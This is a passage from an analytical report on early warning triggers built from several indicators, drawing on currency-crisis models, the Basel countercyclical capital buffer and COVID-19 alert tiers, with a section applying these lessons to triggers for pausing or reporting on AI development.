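Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed the method on which much later work builds, known as signal extraction. It turns each indicator into an alarm that is either on or off. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, describe the steps:

1. Define a crisis. For each month, combine the percentage fall in the currency's value with the percentage fall in the central bank's foreign reserves. A crisis is a month in which the total exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations.
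2. Choose a window. An alarm counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months.
3. Choose a threshold for each indicator, such as the highest 10% of readings in a country's history.
4. Count the hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences.
5. Divide the false alarm rate by the hit rate to get the noise-to-signal ratio. Try other thresholds and keep the one with the lowest ratio.
6. Combine the indicators, giving each a weight of 1 divided by its noise-to-signal ratio. Kaminsky added this step in later work.

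The percentile in step 3 is the same for every country, but it corresponds to different values in different countries. *Currency and Banking Crises* (Kaminsky, 2000) gives the example of a 30% fall in share prices over a year. That may be normal in a small emerging market, but in an industrial country it could mean that a bubble has burst.

Here is an invented example. Two countries have 25 years of monthly data each, or 600 months in all, and five crises between them. That makes 120 months with a crisis less than 24 months away, and 480 quiet months. One indicator gives an alarm in the highest 10% of its readings:

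| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 36 | 24 |
| **No alarm** | 84 | 456 |

The hit rate is 36/120, or 0.30, and the false alarm rate is 24/480, or 0.05. The noise-to-signal ratio is therefore 0.05/0.30, or 0.17. Random alarms would have a ratio of 1, because they would be equally likely before crises and in quiet times. The probability of a crisis after an alarm is 36/60, or 60%, compared with 20% in an average month.

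This indicator gets a weight of 6. Suppose two others have ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, and so get weights of 2 and 1.25. If the indicators with weights of 6 and 1.25 give alarms in the same month, the composite index is 7.25. The economist then finds every past month with a similar index and counts how many came before a crisis. If 40 of 60 did, the estimated probability of a crisis is 67%.

This weight equals an alarm's likelihood ratio in Bayesian updating, but Kaminsky's index adds the ratios instead of multiplying them. Three alarms with a weight of 2 therefore produce the same index as one with a weight of 6, although three independent alarms would be stronger evidence, with a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Checking how often crises followed months with a similar index turns the index into a probability, but this method needs a long record and still assigns both cases the same probability.

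### From past crises to the Asian crisis of 1997

Kaminsky compared four composite indexes on 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries. The first counted alarms, the second gave extreme readings double weight, and the third kept each alarm on for eight more months. The fourth, which used the inverse weights, performed best overall. Its average estimated probability of a currency crisis was 39% in the two years before one and 19% in quiet times.

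Almost no crisis followed a single bad shock, which supports using several indicators. But the number of alarms rose only slightly in the two years before a crisis. The index could show that a country was vulnerable but was little help in predicting when a crisis would come.

Kaminsky had used most of these crises to choose the thresholds and weights, so the results could flatter the method. Berg and Pattillo ran a harder test. They asked how well the method would have predicted the Asian crisis for someone using it just beforehand. They set the thresholds with data up to April 1995, because by April 1997 nobody could yet know whether alarms from later months were false. Then they applied the thresholds to the months from May 1995 to December 1997:

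| Alarm if the estimated probability exceeds | Pre-crisis months with an alarm | Quiet months with an alarm | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 122 | 1 of 338 | 17% |
| 25% | 31 of 122 | 52 of 338 | 63% |

Even with the lower cutoff, the model missed three-quarters of the pre-crisis months. It still did better than guessing, since a crisis followed 37% of the alarms, compared with 24% of the months without an alarm. Of the three models that Berg and Pattillo tested, it was the only one with useful forecasts.

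The list of good indicators also changed. Kaminsky and colleagues had ranked output and share prices among the best. When Berg and Pattillo repeated the analysis with 23 countries and a slightly different period, output, share prices and five more of the 15 indicators had noise-to-signal ratios above 1, which is worse than random. An overvalued exchange rate remained the best indicator, with a ratio of 0.25. Berg and Pattillo also note that governments tend to watch whatever stood out in the last crisis, so an indicator may stop working once people know about it.

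Kaminsky's own account of the Asian crisis is more favourable. The estimated probability of a currency crisis rose to about 100% in Thailand, 80% in the Philippines and 70% in Malaysia, though it barely moved in Indonesia, where the currency also collapsed. However, Kaminsky was writing after the crisis and had added short-term foreign debt to the indicators because it had proved important in that crisis, so the crisis isn't a fair test of them. Berg and Pattillo's test is more reliable because it used a method that economists had proposed before the crisis and counted the results in every month, including for countries that didn't make headlines.

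Edison extended the method at the Federal Reserve in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and came to a similar view. The extended method anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998, but it often missed crises or gave false alarms. Edison saw it as a diagnostic aid that could not replace close monitoring by people.

### Putting a price on each kind of mistake

Step 5 of the method has a flaw, which shows up when the invented indicator has several possible thresholds:

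| Alarm in the highest | Pre-crisis months with an alarm (of 120) | Quiet months with an alarm (of 480) | Noise-to-signal ratio | Usefulness if θ = 0.5 | Usefulness if θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of readings | 60 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 10% of readings | 36 | 24 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5% of readings | 21 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1% of readings | 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

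The strictest threshold has the best noise-to-signal ratio, but it misses 115 of the 120 pre-crisis months. Borio and Drehmann (2009) found the same problem with real data in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*. Minimising the ratio for one of their models gave no false alarms but caught only one crisis in 13. They preferred to minimise the ratio only after requiring the model to catch at least two-thirds of crises.

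The last two columns use a measure from Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, which makes the policymaker's preferences explicit:

loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate

usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − loss

Here θ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the policymaker minds misses compared with false alarms. Without an indicator, a policymaker can either never act, for a loss of θ, or always act, for a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator's usefulness is the reduction in loss compared with the better of these two options. For the 10% threshold and a θ of 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.375, so the usefulness is 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125.

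At a θ of 0.5, ranking the four thresholds by usefulness reverses the order given by the noise-to-signal ratio. At a θ of 0.2, which suits someone who especially wants to avoid false alarms, no threshold is much better than ignoring the indicator.

Policymakers can mistake a θ of 0.5 for a neutral setting, but θ applies to error rates, not to the number of mistakes, so 0.5 makes a missed month worse than a false alarm when pre-crisis months are rare. In this example one month in five is a pre-crisis month, so a θ of 0.5 makes one missed month as bad as four months of false alarms. If only one month in a hundred were a pre-crisis month, the same θ would make one missed month as bad as 99 months of false alarms.

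Alessi and Detken tested how well 89 indicators predicted costly asset price booms, meaning those that led to three years of weak growth, in 18 rich countries from 1979 to 2002. For a θ of 0.5, the best indicator was how far global private credit, relative to GDP, had risen above its trend. It gave an alarm in 82% of the quarters within a year and a half before a costly boom and in 32% of other quarters, for a usefulness of 0.25. But the best indicator's usefulness was only 0.03 for a θ of 0.2, and 0.07 for a θ of 0.8. When a policymaker cares much more about one kind of mistake than the other, even a good indicator is barely better than always acting or never acting.

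Of the two leading indicators, global credit gave persistent warnings about the booms of 2005–2007, but global money supply, which had also performed well in the past, gave none.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve evaluates an indicator without requiring a choice of threshold or θ. It plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that the indicator will be higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis month than in a randomly chosen quiet one. The area is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the points for the four thresholds in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.70.

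*On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises* recommends both the ROC area and a standardised version of usefulness over the noise-to-signal ratio. The ROC area is good for comparing indicators, but when two indicators have the same area, one may still be better at low false alarm rates and the other at high ones. Measuring the area only over the false alarm rates that a policymaker would accept reduces this problem. Someone still has to choose a threshold before an indicator can be used as a trigger.

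### Joint thresholds and the crash of 2008

High asset prices are more dangerous when people have borrowed heavily to buy the assets. In 2002 Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, therefore proposed an alarm that required two things at once. Credit as a share of GDP had to be well above its trend, and so did share prices. They also wanted to include property prices but didn't have enough data. Borio and Drehmann added them seven years later, with this rule:

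alarm = credit gap over its threshold AND (property gap OR share price gap over its threshold)

Each gap is the distance from the long-run trend, and the credit gap acts as a gate.

Borio and Drehmann chose the thresholds using 13 banking crises in 18 industrial countries between 1980 and 2003. The original version, which used only credit and share prices, caught ten of the 13 within three years. The version that added property prices caught nine. Both had a false alarm rate of 4%. This evidence gave no reason to prefer the more complicated rule.

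The original version then failed to warn of the 2008 crisis. It had worked partly because share prices in earlier booms peaked about two years before property prices, so a rise in share prices was also an early sign of a property boom. This time share prices peaked in the early 2000s and property prices in 2006 or later. Nothing in the past data had suggested that this relationship would change.

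The version that included property did better, but its success depended on the thresholds. Borio and Drehmann tried several from the range that had worked well in the past. The lowest thresholds caught four of the seven countries with the clearest crises, or seven of 14 under a looser definition, but gave false alarms in about a third of the quiet years. Some of these alarms counted as false only because they came more than three years before the crisis. The thresholds that had worked best in the past caught only the United States.

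Even that depended on the choice of house price index. The US property gap passed the 25% threshold as early as 2004 with one index, but peaked at just under 16% with the other, so the rule would never have fired.

Borio and Drehmann warn against taking exact thresholds seriously when there are so few crises. With 13 crises, catching one more raises the hit rate by 7.7 percentage points. The best threshold also tends to sit just below the level at which the rule would miss a past crisis, so the rule will miss a new crisis that is slightly milder than the old ones.

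### Sixty possible causes, one that held up

In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tried to explain why some countries suffered more than others. This should have been easier than predicting a crisis, because they already knew one had happened. They measured severity in 107 countries from changes in GDP, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates. Then they looked for links with more than sixty possible causes, including bank regulation, credit growth and house prices, all measured in 2006 or earlier. Only a large rise in share prices before the crisis was reliably linked to severity.

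An update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2011), was not much more encouraging. Few indicators gave a clear and reliable result, though richer countries seemed to have worse crises and countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected from the slowdown.

Rose and Spiegel took this as a bad sign for early warning systems, which have to predict when a crisis will happen as well as where. They suggested that each country's crisis may have had different causes, though that is hard to believe when so many began together. They also suggested that there may have been one shock, either global or spreading from the United States, and that a country's own indicators didn't show how badly it would be hit.

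The last explanation fits what Borio and Drehmann found. Their rule missed Germany and the Netherlands, where banks lost money on foreign investments although there was little sign of a boom at home. Rose and Spiegel deliberately left such links between countries out of their model, so their results are strong evidence against judging each country by its own indicators but weaker evidence that the crisis was unpredictable. A trigger applied to one AI laboratory at a time has the same weakness if the danger comes from a competitor.

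### The Basel buffer: a guide with a number attached

After 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, created the countercyclical capital buffer and tied it to one of the best-performing indicators. The buffer requires banks to build up extra capital, mostly money from shareholders, while credit is growing dangerously fast. When trouble comes, regulators release the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

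The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) links the size of the buffer to the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the distance of total private credit from its long-run trend, in percentage points of GDP. The guide is zero up to a gap of 2 and reaches its maximum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10. In between, it rises in a straight line:

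buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

Suppose private credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%. The gap is 6 percentage points, so the guide is 1.25%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets adjusted for risk) would need another €1.25 billion of capital.

The sliding scale reduces the effect of small measurement errors. A one-point error in the gap changes the buffer by about 0.3 percentage points. With a bright line, the same error could move the buffer between zero and the full 2.5%.

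The guide isn't binding, though. Under the Basel standard, national authorities must calculate and publish the gap, but they can set a different buffer rate if they explain why. The EU calls this approach "guided discretion", according to a legal text on Lexaris, a database of legislation. US law, by contrast, sets fixed capital levels at which supervisors must act against a failing bank.

The Basel Committee had good reasons for leaving room for judgement. It admitted that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times". One problem is that the gap can rise because GDP has fallen. If credit is 150% of GDP and the economy shrinks by 5%, credit rises to 158% of GDP without any new lending. With a trend of 150%, the guide would go from zero to about 1.8%, and banks would have to raise capital during a recession.

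*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, an article from the Bank for International Settlements, accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit but defends it as a robust single indicator of growing financial risk across many countries and crises. This is a reasonable argument for using the gap as a starting point, but it doesn't show that regulators should follow the gap automatically.

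### What regulators did with the guide

Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, studied how European authorities have set the buffer since 2014. They found that the authorities did not follow the Basel guide's published formula or rely on the other indicators recommended by the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's financial stability watchdog.

That could be good judgement, since the guide has known faults, or it could be reluctance to act. Alessi and Detken explain why reluctance is likely. A central banker who stops a boom because of a false alarm faces public anger. If the alarm was real and the action worked, no crisis follows to prove it, and critics can still complain that policy was too tight. Alessi and Detken therefore think that most central bankers have a θ below 0.5. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the current version of the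 guidance, also mentions a "potential inaction bias" when it recommends tools for single sectors, such as housing.

Regulators also doubted the gap itself, because its first estimate can be wrong. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in 2011 that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap. Most of the revision came from changes in the estimated trend, rather than from corrections to the credit or GDP figures. The trend is hardest to estimate at the end of a series, which is where regulators need it.

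Suppose that credit keeps growing quickly for three years after the gap of 6 in the earlier example. The trend fitted to the new data is steeper, and its value for the original year rises from 144% of GDP to 149%. The gap for that year shrinks from 6 to 1 and the guide falls from 1.25% to zero, but by then banks have already raised the capital.

Supporters of the gap can reply that later revisions don't matter if the first estimate predicts crises. Borio and Drehmann calculated each year's trend using only data up to that year, and the gap was still useful. This answers part of the objection, but Borio and Drehmann, like Alessi and Detken, chose their thresholds with knowledge of past crises. Alessi and Detken also used the latest revised data instead of the figures available at the time. Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) warn in *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time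 Data* that tests on revised data can create a false sense of security.

Credit indicators also could not have predicted the pandemic shock of 2020, which had nothing to do with excessive credit. Many countries released their buffers that year to help banks keep lending, the first time regulators had used them widely in a downturn. A country that had waited for the credit gap to open before building a buffer might have had none to release.

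Some authorities have since adopted a positive neutral rate, under which banks hold some buffer even when risks look normal. The Basel Committee's 2026 guidance allows this but does not require it. According to the guidance, such a buffer protects against sudden shocks, including those unrelated to credit. The guidance also cites a concern that banks may be reluctant to use their other capital reserves in a crisis, but more willing to use capital that regulators have explicitly released.

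The guidance keeps the credit gap as a common reference point, and regulators can still raise the buffer when they see risks building up. But where they set a positive neutral rate, basic protection is in place even if no one notices the danger in time.

### The EU's imbalance scoreboard

The EU has also tried a dashboard with official thresholds but no formula for the response. Under the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure, which began in 2011, the European Commission checks each member state against a scoreboard of indicators such as private debt, house prices and unemployment. A country crosses the current account threshold if its deficit averages more than 4% of GDP over three years, or its surplus more than 6%.

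Under EU law, the Commission must not read the scoreboard mechanically, so crossing a threshold has no automatic consequence. Commission economists interpret the figures and decide which countries need an in-depth review. If a review finds excessive imbalances, the member states' governments can open a formal procedure, which can eventually lead to fines for countries that use the euro.

In the first decade of its macroeconomic imbalance scoreboard, the EU never opened a formal excessive imbalance procedure, although the Commission found excessive imbalances in several countries. Germany's current account surplus stayed above the threshold of 6% of GDP for years. The Commission reviewed it repeatedly and urged Germany to invest more, but did not propose the formal procedure.

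The scoreboard made the Commission examine Germany's surplus in public, which it might otherwise have avoided. But the thresholds came with no recommended response, so they gave much less guidance than the Basel formula about what should follow. By contrast, a regulator who sets a buffer of, say, 0.5% when the Basel guide gives 1.25% has to explain the difference.

### Applying this to AI

The table of hits and misses is easy to copy once someone defines the event and the time window. Without a window, an alarm can never be counted as false, because the event could still happen later. Anthropic's November 2026 forecast to investors had no window. If the company had said it expected overall progress to reach twice the baseline rate within twelve months, METR could later have checked the forecast.

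A regulator could also state its θ for each action. For a pause, θ might be low, because a needless pause is expensive. Alessi and Detken's results suggest that at a low θ, even a good indicator may be little better than never acting, so a trigger for a pause would need much stronger evidence than the financial indicators provide. For a confidential report, θ might be very high, because a report takes little work and a miss could do serious harm. It may then be simplest to require a report every quarter, with no trigger. Similarly, banks hold positive neutral buffers whether or not an indicator gives a warning.

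New benchmark results can change the scores of old models on Epoch AI's capability index. The measured acceleration also depends on the latest few models, just as the credit gap depends on the end of its trend. Laboratories should therefore save each reading as they first calculated it, along with the version of the index they used. Otherwise, a later test of the trigger will use better data than decision-makers had at the time.

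Economists have two advantages that do not carry over to AI self-acceleration. They have a record of dozens of crises, while nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion. They also have official statistics. Central banks and statistics offices collect figures on credit and GDP under common definitions, and the law requires banks to supply much of the data. Anthropic, by contrast, chooses how to measure its own progress and how much to publish.

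Even with these advantages, the currency crisis model gave alarms in only about 25% of pre-crisis months and 15% of quiet months in its test on the Asian crisis. If a laboratory had five independent indicators of that quality, a rule requiring three of them to give alarms would have a hit rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 3%. Requiring only one would raise the hit rate to 76%, but also the false alarm rate to 56%. Counting rules worked well with invented indicators that each caught 80% of dangerous accelerations, but they can't produce a reliable trigger from a few weak indicators.

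## How did multi-indicator COVID-19 triggers work in Britain and the United States?

The COVID-19 pandemic left a much richer record of triggers in use than financial crises have. Officials set restrictions for hundreds of places at once and could see within weeks how many people had become seriously ill, whereas economists may wait a decade for the next crisis to test a model. England's ministers had a dashboard of five indicators with no fixed cut-offs. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combined two and later three indicators by a published rule. Germany and the city of Austin, Texas, are useful comparisons because each relied on a single number.

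### England's five indicators

In October 2020 the UK government began sorting areas of England into three tiers, with the strictest rules in Tier 3. A national lockdown replaced the tiers in November, and a tougher version took effect on 2 December. The UK government's *England Briefing* (2020) lists the five indicators behind the December allocation:

- new cases in people of all ages;
- new cases in people over 60;
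- how fast cases were rising or falling;
- the share of tests that were positive;
- pressure on the National Health Service (NHS), including projected bed occupancy.

None of the indicators had a published cut-off. Officials argued that they had to read the indicators together and in their wider context. They did publish a grid that combined the level of infection with its direction. An area with "very high" infection stayed in Tier 3 unless it was improving, in which case it could stay there or move down to Tier 2. But the briefing did not define "very high", and most of the country was improving that week, so the grid left many decisions open. UK ministers made the final choice on the advice of public health officials, and could also consider local circumstances.

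Here are four of the areas, with weekly cases per 100,000 people:

| Area | Cases, all ages | Cases, over 60 | Change in a week | Positive tests | Comment on hospitals | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent and Medway | 303 | 218 | +19% | 10% | Admissions rising | 3 |
| Warwickshire, Coventry and Solihull | 236 | 182 | −18% | 9% | Pressure still high | 3 |
| Warrington and Cheshire | 209 | 175 | −27% | 8% | 150 COVID-19 inpatients at one hospital trust | 2 |
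| London | 187 | 143 | −1% | 9% | Admissions rising in the east and north | 2 |

Warrington and Cheshire had only slightly lower figures than the Warwickshire area but was placed one tier lower. Cases there were falling faster, which may explain the difference, but outsiders could not check because the rate of fall had no stated weight. Hospital pressure was even harder to compare because the briefing gives the number of COVID-19 inpatients, but not as a share of the beds available in each area.

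An area's tier also depended on how its boundaries were drawn. Ministers put Slough in Tier 3 by itself, with 326 cases per 100,000, and left the rest of Berkshire in Tier 2. Scarborough had 334, and a higher rate than Slough among people over 60, but it stayed in Tier 2 with the rest of North Yorkshire. Its cases were falling quickly, and officials had also decided to split areas only in "exceptional circumstances", which they did not define. By 17 December they were making more local decisions, such as treating Waverley separately from the rest of Surrey. The UK government's *Review of local restriction tiers* (2020) explains that officials also considered "human geographies" such as travel patterns, another factor without a cut-off.

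Local leaders could also bargain because there was no fixed rule. In October 2020, ministers argued with Greater Manchester's leaders for more than a week, mainly over financial support, before imposing Tier 3 restrictions there.

### One indicator would have given the same tiers

A single indicator is enough to reproduce the December allocation, although five were supposed to be read together. If ministers had looked only at cases in all ages, and had put every area above 220 per 100,000 in Tier 3 and every area below 75 in Tier 1, each of the 46 areas in the briefing would have been in the tier it was actually given. Cut-offs of 180 and 50 for cases in people over 60 work equally well.

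It is easy to find cut-offs that fit once the answers are known, so this doesn't show how ministers decided. But it does show that a simple case threshold could have produced the same decisions without the other indicators. This is probably because the indicators were closely related. Areas with many cases also tended to have many infected older people, many positive tests and busy hospitals. If the government had published a case threshold of 220, people in Warrington would have known how close they were to Tier 3.

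The match might not have lasted. In mid-December ministers kept Greater Manchester in Tier 3 partly because cases in some boroughs had stopped falling, which a threshold for the level of cases can't detect.

The rate of change was also informative in Kent and Medway, where cases rose by 19% in a week during a national lockdown, the steepest rise of any area in the briefing. Scientists soon traced the rise to a new, more contagious variant, later named Alpha. The case rate was enough to put Kent in Tier 3, but it didn't show that something new was happening. An indicator can therefore help people understand a situation even if it doesn't change the decision.

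### Did the tiers slow the epidemic?

Studies of the October tiers found small effects. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Tier 1 did almost nothing, Tier 2 reduced transmission by about 6% and Tier 3 by about 23%. A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated reductions of only about 2% for Tier 2 and 10% for Tier 3. Just before the tiers began, each infected person was infecting about 1.3 others. A 6% cut lowers that to 1.22, so the epidemic keeps growing, and a 23% cut lowers it to 1.0, which only holds the epidemic steady. Better indicators could not have fixed this, because the restrictions were too weak even when officials chose the right tier.

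The process was also slow. The December tiers used case figures from 13 to 19 November, about two weeks before the restrictions began on 2 December. At Kent's growth rate of 19% a week, cases would rise by almost half between the middle of that week and the start of the restrictions.

The tougher December rules did not contain Alpha either. The UK government added a fourth tier on 20 December and had placed most of England in it by the 30 December review. A national lockdown replaced the tiers in the first week of January 2021.

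### The CDC's two systems

In the United States, the CDC used exact cut-offs. Its 2021 measure of community transmission had two indicators, each covering seven days:

| Indicator | Low | Moderate | Substantial | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per 100,000 people | Under 10 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
| Positive tests | Under 5% | 5–7.9% | 8–9.9% | 10% or more |

If the two indicators gave different levels, the CDC used the higher one, so either indicator could raise the level alone, as in an OR rule. At the Substantial or High level, the CDC recommended that everyone wear a mask in indoor public spaces.

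By early 2022 vaccines and earlier infections had made the average case less dangerous, and many people were testing themselves at home without reporting the result. The CDC therefore looked for indicators that correlated with intensive care use and deaths three weeks later. According to *Scientific Rationale summary COVID 19 Community Levels* (2022), the agency chose hospital admissions and bed occupancy, and kept cases as a possible early sign. It dropped test positivity, intensive care occupancy and measures of weekly change.

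CDC's *COVID-19 Community Levels* (2022) combines the three indicators as follows, with cases and admissions counted per 100,000 people over seven days:

| New cases | Hospital indicator | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | New COVID-19 admissions | Under 10 | 10–19.9 | 20 or more |
| Under 200 | Beds with COVID-19 patients | Under 10% | 10–14.9% | 15% or more |
| 200 or more | New COVID-19 admissions | Not possible | Under 10 | 10 or more |
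| 200 or more | Beds with COVID-19 patients | Not possible | Under 10% | 10% or more |

The case rate determined which cut-offs applied, and the worse of the two hospital indicators then set the level. The CDC advised indoor masks for everyone only at the High level.

### Los Angeles County under both systems

On 3 March 2022, Los Angeles County had 111 new cases and 7.4 hospital admissions per 100,000 people, according to the CDC's *U.S. COVID-19 Community Levels by County Map* (2022). Under the 2021 measure, 100 cases per 100,000 were enough for a High rating, whatever the share of positive tests. Under Community Levels, a county with fewer than 200 cases per 100,000 could be rated Low if it had fewer than 10 admissions per 100,000 and bed occupancy under 10%. The CDC rated Los Angeles County Low, so its bed occupancy must have been under 10%.

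The same county was therefore at the top of one scale and the bottom of the other. Both scales remained in use because the CDC told hospitals and nursing homes to keep following the older measure.

The new system combined several indicators but still had a bright line at 200 cases per 100,000, so a small difference in cases could change a county's level. Hillsborough County in Florida was rated High, with 202 cases per 100,000 and 14.5 admissions. Neighbouring Pinellas County had the same admissions figure but 136 cases, and was rated Medium. Three fewer cases per 100,000 would probably have made Hillsborough Medium too.

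When the CDC announced the change on 25 February 2022, its map looked much safer overnight, although infections had not suddenly fallen. *CDC updates indoor mask mandates* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2022) reports that the new recommendations allowed about 70% of Americans to go unmasked indoors.

The CDC's figures help explain the size of the shift. In its analysis, 100 weekly cases per 100,000 corresponded to six to ten admissions and 3–4% of beds. If those numbers rise in proportion, a typical county would reach High at about 200 cases, twice the old threshold, because it would then have 12 to 20 admissions.

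The CDC had good medical reasons for the change. But several governors had already announced the end of their mask mandates that month, so people could easily suspect that the CDC had changed the measure for political reasons. An agency that revises a threshold under public pressure will struggle to dispel this suspicion, even if the new threshold is better.

### How well did Community Levels predict deaths?

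Joshua Salomon and Alyssa Bilinski, researchers in health policy, tested the new system soon after its launch. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CDC implements a community level metrics program* reports that three weeks after reaching High, areas averaged 2.6 deaths a week per 100,000 people. Across the United States, that would be about 1,200 deaths a day. A warning that comes shortly before so many deaths may be accurate but too late to prevent them. Lower thresholds would have given earlier warnings but more false alarms, and Salomon and Bilinski stressed that the choice depends on values as well as statistics.

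The levels also changed often. In *Evaluation of the United States definitions for COVID-19 community risk levels*, Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues (2022) applied them to two years of data and found that about a quarter of counties changed level from one week to the next. A county at Medium had only a 30% chance of staying there for three weeks, compared with 63% at Low and 57% at High. Medium covered a narrow range, so small changes in either direction could take a county out of it. When Mokhtar and colleagues lowered the bed occupancy cut-off from 10% to 5%, the chance of staying at Medium for three weeks rose to 45%.

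Missing data may have caused some of the switching between levels. To protect privacy, a hospital's figures were hidden when it had fewer than four COVID-19 patients in beds, which affected about 40% of the entries. When Mokhtar and colleagues left those entries out instead of simulating them, the chance of staying at the same level for three weeks rose to 84% at Low and 82% at High, but only to 35% at Medium.

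In *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023) tested how long fixed thresholds stay accurate. They tried to predict, three weeks ahead, whether a state would have more than one death per 100,000 people a week. They chose the cut-offs that worked best for April to December 2021, using cases, admissions, bed occupancy and several combinations of these. The cut-offs were right 83–87% of the time in that period, but only 45–68% of the time from January to September 2022.

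A threshold of five admissions per 100,000 was more than 90% accurate for states in three of the quarters studied, but less than 50% accurate in the middle of 2022, when admissions were still common but fewer of them led to deaths. The best fixed rule for states in 2022 predicted that states with high mortality would still have it three weeks later, and that other states would still not.

Bilinski and colleagues proposed a threshold that adapts. Each week a statistical model learns from recent weeks how indicators relate to deaths three weeks later, then estimates the probability of high mortality in each place. The policymaker chooses w, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Acting is better than waiting when p × w, the expected cost of a miss, exceeds 1 − p, the expected cost of a false alarm. This gives the rule:

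act if p > 1 / (1 + w)

Someone who considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability of the event exceeds one-third, while someone who considers a false alarm twice as bad as a miss should wait until it exceeds two-thirds. This weighting of misses against false alarms has the same purpose as θ in the financial models, but it compares individual mistakes instead of error rates, so its meaning doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

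The adaptive rules were right 77–83% of the time in 2022. Versions that used only admissions and the current death rate category did as well as versions with all three indicators, so the improvement came from updating the rule rather than adding signals. In simulations, however, adaptive rules did worse than fixed ones when waves were very sharp, because there was too little recent data near the threshold. Bilinski and colleagues compare the method to a fire alarm that sounds once a surge has begun, and recommend acting earlier if an unusually lethal variant appears abroad.

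### From three indicators to one

In May 2023 the CDC replaced Community Levels with levels based on hospital admissions alone. *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues, 2023) had compared the two systems across 3,220 counties over 13 months. The two systems gave the same level more than 99% of the time. Most of the disagreements came in February and March 2022, when cases were high, as in Hillsborough County.

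With these cut-offs, admissions would usually reach a threshold before bed occupancy did, so occupancy would rarely change the result. By the CDC's conversion, a county with 10 admissions per 100,000 people would usually have only 3–7% of its beds filled by COVID-19 patients, well below the 10% cut-off.

Cases were supposed to provide early warning, but Scobie and colleagues found that from April 2022 they led admissions by only one day:

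| Indicator | Timing compared with hospital admissions |
|---|---|
| Positive tests; emergency department visits | 4 days earlier |
| New cases | 1 day earlier |
| Inpatient beds occupied | 3 days later |
| Intensive care beds occupied | 4 days later |
| Deaths, by date of death | 8 days later |
| Deaths, from the older system of reported totals | 21 days later |

These are minimum delays for someone using the data as they arrive, because recent reports are often incomplete.

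The same study found that after April 2022 each hospital admission corresponded to about half as many occupied intensive care beds as before, probably because of immunity, better treatment and changes in the virus. As a result, a threshold for admissions that had once indicated full intensive care units was now reached with only about half as many of those beds occupied.

### Single numbers in New York and Germany

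New York City's rule was even simpler than the CDC's. The city would close its public schools if 3% of its coronavirus tests were positive. It reached 3% in November 2020 and closed the schools, but within two weeks the mayor dropped the threshold and announced that younger pupils would return. The rule produced a clear decision, but it relied on an indicator that, as Bilinski and colleagues note, had not reliably predicted transmission in schools.

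In March 2021, Germany's federal and state governments agreed on an "emergency brake" that would tighten restrictions wherever weekly cases exceeded 100 per 100,000 people. States had discretion over applying it and some were slow to do so, so the federal parliament made the rule automatic in April. Districts that had been above 100 for three days in a row came under a night curfew and limits on private meetings. Above 165, schools had to stop most in-person teaching. The restrictions ended only after five working days below the threshold, so they switched on and off less often.

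The curfew threshold left little room to argue about whether a district qualified, but politicians had bargained over the numbers. The government's draft set the school threshold at 200, and the governing parties negotiated it down to 165. A bright line can remove discretion from applying a rule and still leave plenty in choosing the threshold.

Germany's weekly case rate fell from around 165 per 100,000 in late April to about 5 by the end of June, when the emergency brake expired. It is hard to tell how much of this fall the brake caused. Cases began falling within days of its start, too soon for new restrictions to explain the whole change. Vaccination was also speeding up, and the weather was getting warmer. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the main restrictions in November 2021.

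By then Germany had stopped relying on cases alone. Vaccinated people could still be infected but were much less likely to need hospital care, so 100 cases now led to fewer admissions than in April. From September 2021 the law made hospital admissions the leading indicator and required states to consider cases, intensive care capacity and vaccination as well. States could set their own thresholds until November, when federal and state leaders agreed on common ones of 3, 6 and 9 admissions per 100,000. But hospitals often reported admissions late, so the first published figure was too low when cases were rising. The new indicator was closer to the harm officials wanted to prevent, but it gave a slower warning.

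### How Austin chose its thresholds

Austin began with a goal and worked backwards to a threshold. The city wanted to keep its intensive care units from overflowing with as little time under strict restrictions as possible. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, describe the method:

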